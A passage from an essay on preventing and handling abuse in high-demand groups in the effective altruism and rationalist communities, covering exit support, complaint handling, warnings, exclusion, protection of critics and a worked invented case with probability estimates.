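A well-known rule also lets nervous members back out without embarrassment. In the last years of a British campaign against an animal-testing company, many activists feared prison. According to Busher and colleagues, these activists could favour milder tactics without losing face because they could talk about winning public support.

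The evidence for firm rules is weak, but so are the objections to them. The main drawback of firm rules is that someone planning violence may learn to keep quiet about it. A rule is failing when members start discussing exceptions, or when a prominent person breaks it and keeps his position. The leaders of the British National Party (BNP), a far-right party, issued a handbook of conduct but hesitated to punish activists, who could easily have joined a rival group.

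### Making it possible to leave

Brennan recommends that people keep their work, housing and therapy separate. At Leverage Research these merged without anyone planning it. Living together saved money, and when researchers had mental health crises, it seemed kind for their employer to look after them. The argument for separation is strong in theory, but no study has tested it. Separation is also expensive where rents are high, and some shared houses, such as Benton House, have done their residents a lot of good.

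A cheaper safeguard is to make sure that nobody is the employer, landlord and therapist of the same person. Funders can do the most to keep these roles separate, by refusing to pay for staff housing unless the residents hold the lease and by paying for therapists from outside the community. The separation has failed if someone who resigns has to move out the same week, or if a manager knows what an employee said in a counselling session.

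People also need somewhere to go if they leave. One of Brennan's interviewees had known people who did well in organisations where others suffered, and thought a major difference was whether people felt secure enough to push back or leave. According to CREST, many people find it easier to leave with a companion, or when a friend or relative will take them in for a while. Some stay because they don't know which organisations could help.

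Brennan advises individuals to keep several groups of friends, including some outside the community, and to be careful about joining a high-demand group if they have nowhere else to go. The community should be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety. It also shouldn't treat people who can't get one as if their lives were pointless, because someone who would still be respected as a nurse or a programmer has less reason to stay in a bad project.

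A movement could also set up a fund to help people leave. Grants of $4,000, enough for a deposit and some rent in many cities, would cost $60,000 a year for 15 people. Some recipients would not have been in danger, but requiring proof of abuse would turn away people who were not ready to talk about it. The evidence is encouraging but weak. Busher and colleagues mention that programmes against gang violence in American cities have had particular success when they offer people a way to leave that protects their reputation, though gangs are very different from group houses. If people still leave only after a breakdown, the help is not reaching them early enough.

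### Handling complaints

Victims and witnesses need to be able to report abuse to someone who is neither a friend of the accused nor answerable to him. In effective altruism, this is mainly the role of the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the centre's *Community health* page, the team advises people who have faced conflict or unfair treatment, and helps organisations, events and local groups manage risks. The team has no authority over most of them. "Ultimately we don't control community members' decisions," a team member said in *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023).

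The team's handling of the complaint about the charity trustee who resigned in 2023 led to an outside review. Zabel, Beckstead and McCauley announced for the British board of his charity, Effective Ventures, that a law firm would examine his conduct and the team's response. In 2024 the charity's boards reported that he had repeatedly made advances to younger and less influential women, and that the team had made important but unintentional mistakes. The caseworker was his friend, and no policy required her to hand over the case or tell the boards about it. Few people checked her decisions. She told the full boards only after *Time* had described him anonymously.

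The boards banned him from their events for two years and ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to involve senior people. The caseworker published a list of her own mistakes, including not asking one of the women for her side of the story. She said caseworkers now check important cases with one another.

These reforms did not prevent a failure inside the Centre. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, a former employee writes that she had been raped outside work, and that in November 2024 a colleague sent several managers a document containing a sexualised description of the rape. She contacted the community health team, but as she understands it, the Centre told the team to stay out of a personnel matter. Nobody took protective action for about nine months, although the chief executive had received the document.

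After she made a formal complaint, outside lawyers found that the document was harassment. She resigned because the Centre still expected her to share an office with the colleague who had written it. On appeal, a second outside investigator found that it was sexual harassment under British law and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague then left, and the Centre paid her a settlement that did not require her to stay silent. The chief executive has publicly apologised for serious mistakes and said that staff had focused on the workplace complaints that were the document's main subject.

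Outside investigations of both cases provide fairly good evidence that internal complaint handling can fail when the accused is powerful or the institution itself is at fault. The evidence that outside handling prevents abuse is much weaker, because the investigators arrived after the harm. The organisations under investigation also chose and paid the investigators.

The team still has conflicts of interest. In late November 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* page listed five community health staff, led by the caseworker from the 2023 case. One of the five also advises EA Funds, which awards grants, so people who hope for a grant may hesitate to complain. A serious complaint can also threaten the Centre's own goals of growth and a better brand for the movement. The Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that participation in its programmes grew by 20 to 25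 per cent in 2025, and lists improving the brand among its priorities.

A service paid for in advance by several funders and managed by none of them would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would cost more and its staff would know less about the community. Long delays between a report and the first action, and victims who go to journalists first, are better signs of failure than the number of complaints, which depends partly on trust.

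### Sharing warnings

An abusive leader can move to a new group whose members know nothing about him. Effective Ventures now asks the community health team about trustee candidates before appointing them. Rationalists have relied more on individual organisers and public posts. In 2023 a member of the team that runs LessWrong spent months collecting complaints about Nonlinear and then published them, although Nonlinear had asked for another week to supply evidence in its defence.

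A useful warning includes what the person did, when, who saw it, and how many independent sources there are. Suppose that 5 per cent of leaders are abusive, and that an abusive leader is five times as likely as a harmless one to be reported for abuse. One report raises the chance that the leader is abusive to 21 per cent, and two independent reports raise it to 57 per cent. If the second person is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 21 per cent.

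Sharing warnings about leaders plausibly helps, but the evidence is weak, and a false warning can end someone's career or lead to a libel suit. Organisers can limit the damage by telling only people who have a decision to make, and by sending any correction to everyone who received the warning. The system is failing if funders keep discovering a leader's record after paying him, or if warnings criticise people without saying what they did.

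### Excluding a group or staying in contact

Excluding a harmful group protects newcomers, because its leader can no longer recruit them at the community's events. But it can also cut the group's members off from people who might change their minds. Brennan advises friends of someone whose group is going wrong to stay in touch, have normal conversations, and avoid attacking the group or making the person defend it. CREST warns that a direct challenge can strengthen a person's commitment, and adds that people who are only partly involved in a group sometimes help to reform it.

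The BNP is the clearest example of exclusion going wrong. The party had set up Combat 18 to protect itself from anti-fascists, but after winning a council seat in 1993 it turned towards elections and banned its members from belonging to the group. Busher and colleagues conclude that the ban arguably backfired, because the party's moderates lost their remaining influence over Combat 18 and the group became more violent. Combat 18 later collapsed in a feud that ended in the murder of one of its own circle. The ban may not have been the main cause, since the group might have become more violent anyway once the party gave up street fighting. PauseAI faced the same problem on a much smaller scale, since it had no say over Stop AI's tactics after expelling that group's founders.

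Excluding a group can lower one risk while raising another. In an invented example, staying in contact with a group carries a 2 per cent chance that the group will kill someone and a 20 per cent chance that its leader will abuse a newcomer he meets at an event. Excluding the group raises the first figure to 3 per cent and lowers the second to 5 per cent. An organiser would have to weigh a slightly higher risk of a killing against a much lower risk of abuse, and nobody has the data to estimate either effect.

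Organisers can often reduce the harms of both exclusion and contact by treating access and friendship separately. They can bar the people who did harm from events, grants and positions of trust, while friends keep inviting the group's other members to dinner. However, newcomers may take a friendly visit as an endorsement. If the group's members lose touch with everyone in the community, exclusion has probably gone too far. If their friends begin making excuses for the leader or introducing newcomers to him, contact is doing more harm than good.

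### Protecting unusual ideas and critics

Some members will object that watching odd groups discourages original thought. The objection is serious in communities that value acting on unusual conclusions, and most odd groups are harmless. Organisers can answer much of it by judging what people do rather than what they believe. For example, a rule against counselling one's own employees doesn't stop anybody from developing a new theory of the mind. The exception is a belief that members should hurt people. Friends should take that belief seriously before anybody acts on it, but they should argue with the believer and stay close rather than support an immediate ban.

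Others fear that a central body will use safety rules to silence its critics. Some members write on the communities' forums that they avoid the community health team because they expect official processes to protect people with status. They have some reason to distrust the team, because a staff member once passed a critic's confidential draft to the prominent effective altruist it criticised. The staff member later said this had been a mistake.

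The best protection is to keep restrictions on access separate from restrictions on speech. When Effective Ventures banned its former trustee from events, it set an end date and specified that he could still post on the movement's forum. Central bodies could go further by publishing their grounds for exclusion and the number of people they exclude each year. They could also let people appeal to someone outside the movement, which would help a critic whose conference ticket is withdrawn soon after they publish an article.

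### An invented group, stage by stage

Seven people who met at a city's rationalist meetup rent a house together. The founder holds the lease, runs a small charity that employs four of the others, and leads sessions about the residents' hidden motives that often last past midnight. The charity has applied for a $60,000 grant.

If 10 per cent of live-in groups are abusive, and this combination of signs is three times as common in abusive groups as in harmless ones, the chance that this group is abusive is 25 per cent. A ban or a public warning would then be unfair, because the group is probably harmless. The meetup's organiser should keep inviting all seven and take an interest in their work. The funder can offer the grant on condition that the residents share the lease and the founder stops counselling his employees, since a harmless group would lose little by agreeing.

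Four months later the lease hasn't changed, and three residents have stopped coming to the meetup. One tells an old friend that outsiders can't understand what the group is doing. The residents' absence adds only a little to the evidence of abuse, because overwork or a quarrel could explain it. The unchanged lease breaks the funder's condition, which is enough reason to withhold the next payment. The friend should invite the resident to a film or for a walk, and avoid asking them to defend the house. The organiser can send details of the exit fund and the complaints service to everyone on the mailing list, so that nobody in the house feels singled out.

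Then a resident moves out and reports that the founder slept with two employees he was counselling and cut the pay of a third who objected. If a detailed first-hand report like this is ten times as likely to come from an abusive group as from one that isn't, the chance of abuse rises from 25 to 77 per cent. If the former resident consents, the organiser should pass the report to an investigator who has no friends in the house. Until the investigator finishes, the organiser should bar the founder from events but let the other residents come. The funder should stop paying the charity and offer its employees two months' wages directly, because otherwise they would depend on the founder even more. The former resident should normally decide whether to go to the police, unless a child or someone else is in immediate danger. If the investigator finds that the report was false, the organiser should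 let the founder return to events and tell everyone who had heard the report that it was false.

A month later one of the remaining residents tells the old friend that the woman who complained "has to be stopped", and asks for her new address. The friend should refuse, call the police that day and make sure the woman is warned. Even if nine out of ten such remarks lead to no violence, this is right because a false alarm does far less harm than a killing. The organiser shouldn't confront the residents or begin another internal inquiry, which could alert the resident and delay the police. If the police agree, the friend should go on answering the resident's ordinary messages, because the friend may be the only person outside the house still in touch with the resident.

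If the police find no plan and a year passes without incident, the organiser should review each restriction separately. The founder may have to stay away for good, but the residents who harmed nobody should be welcome at the meetup throughout.
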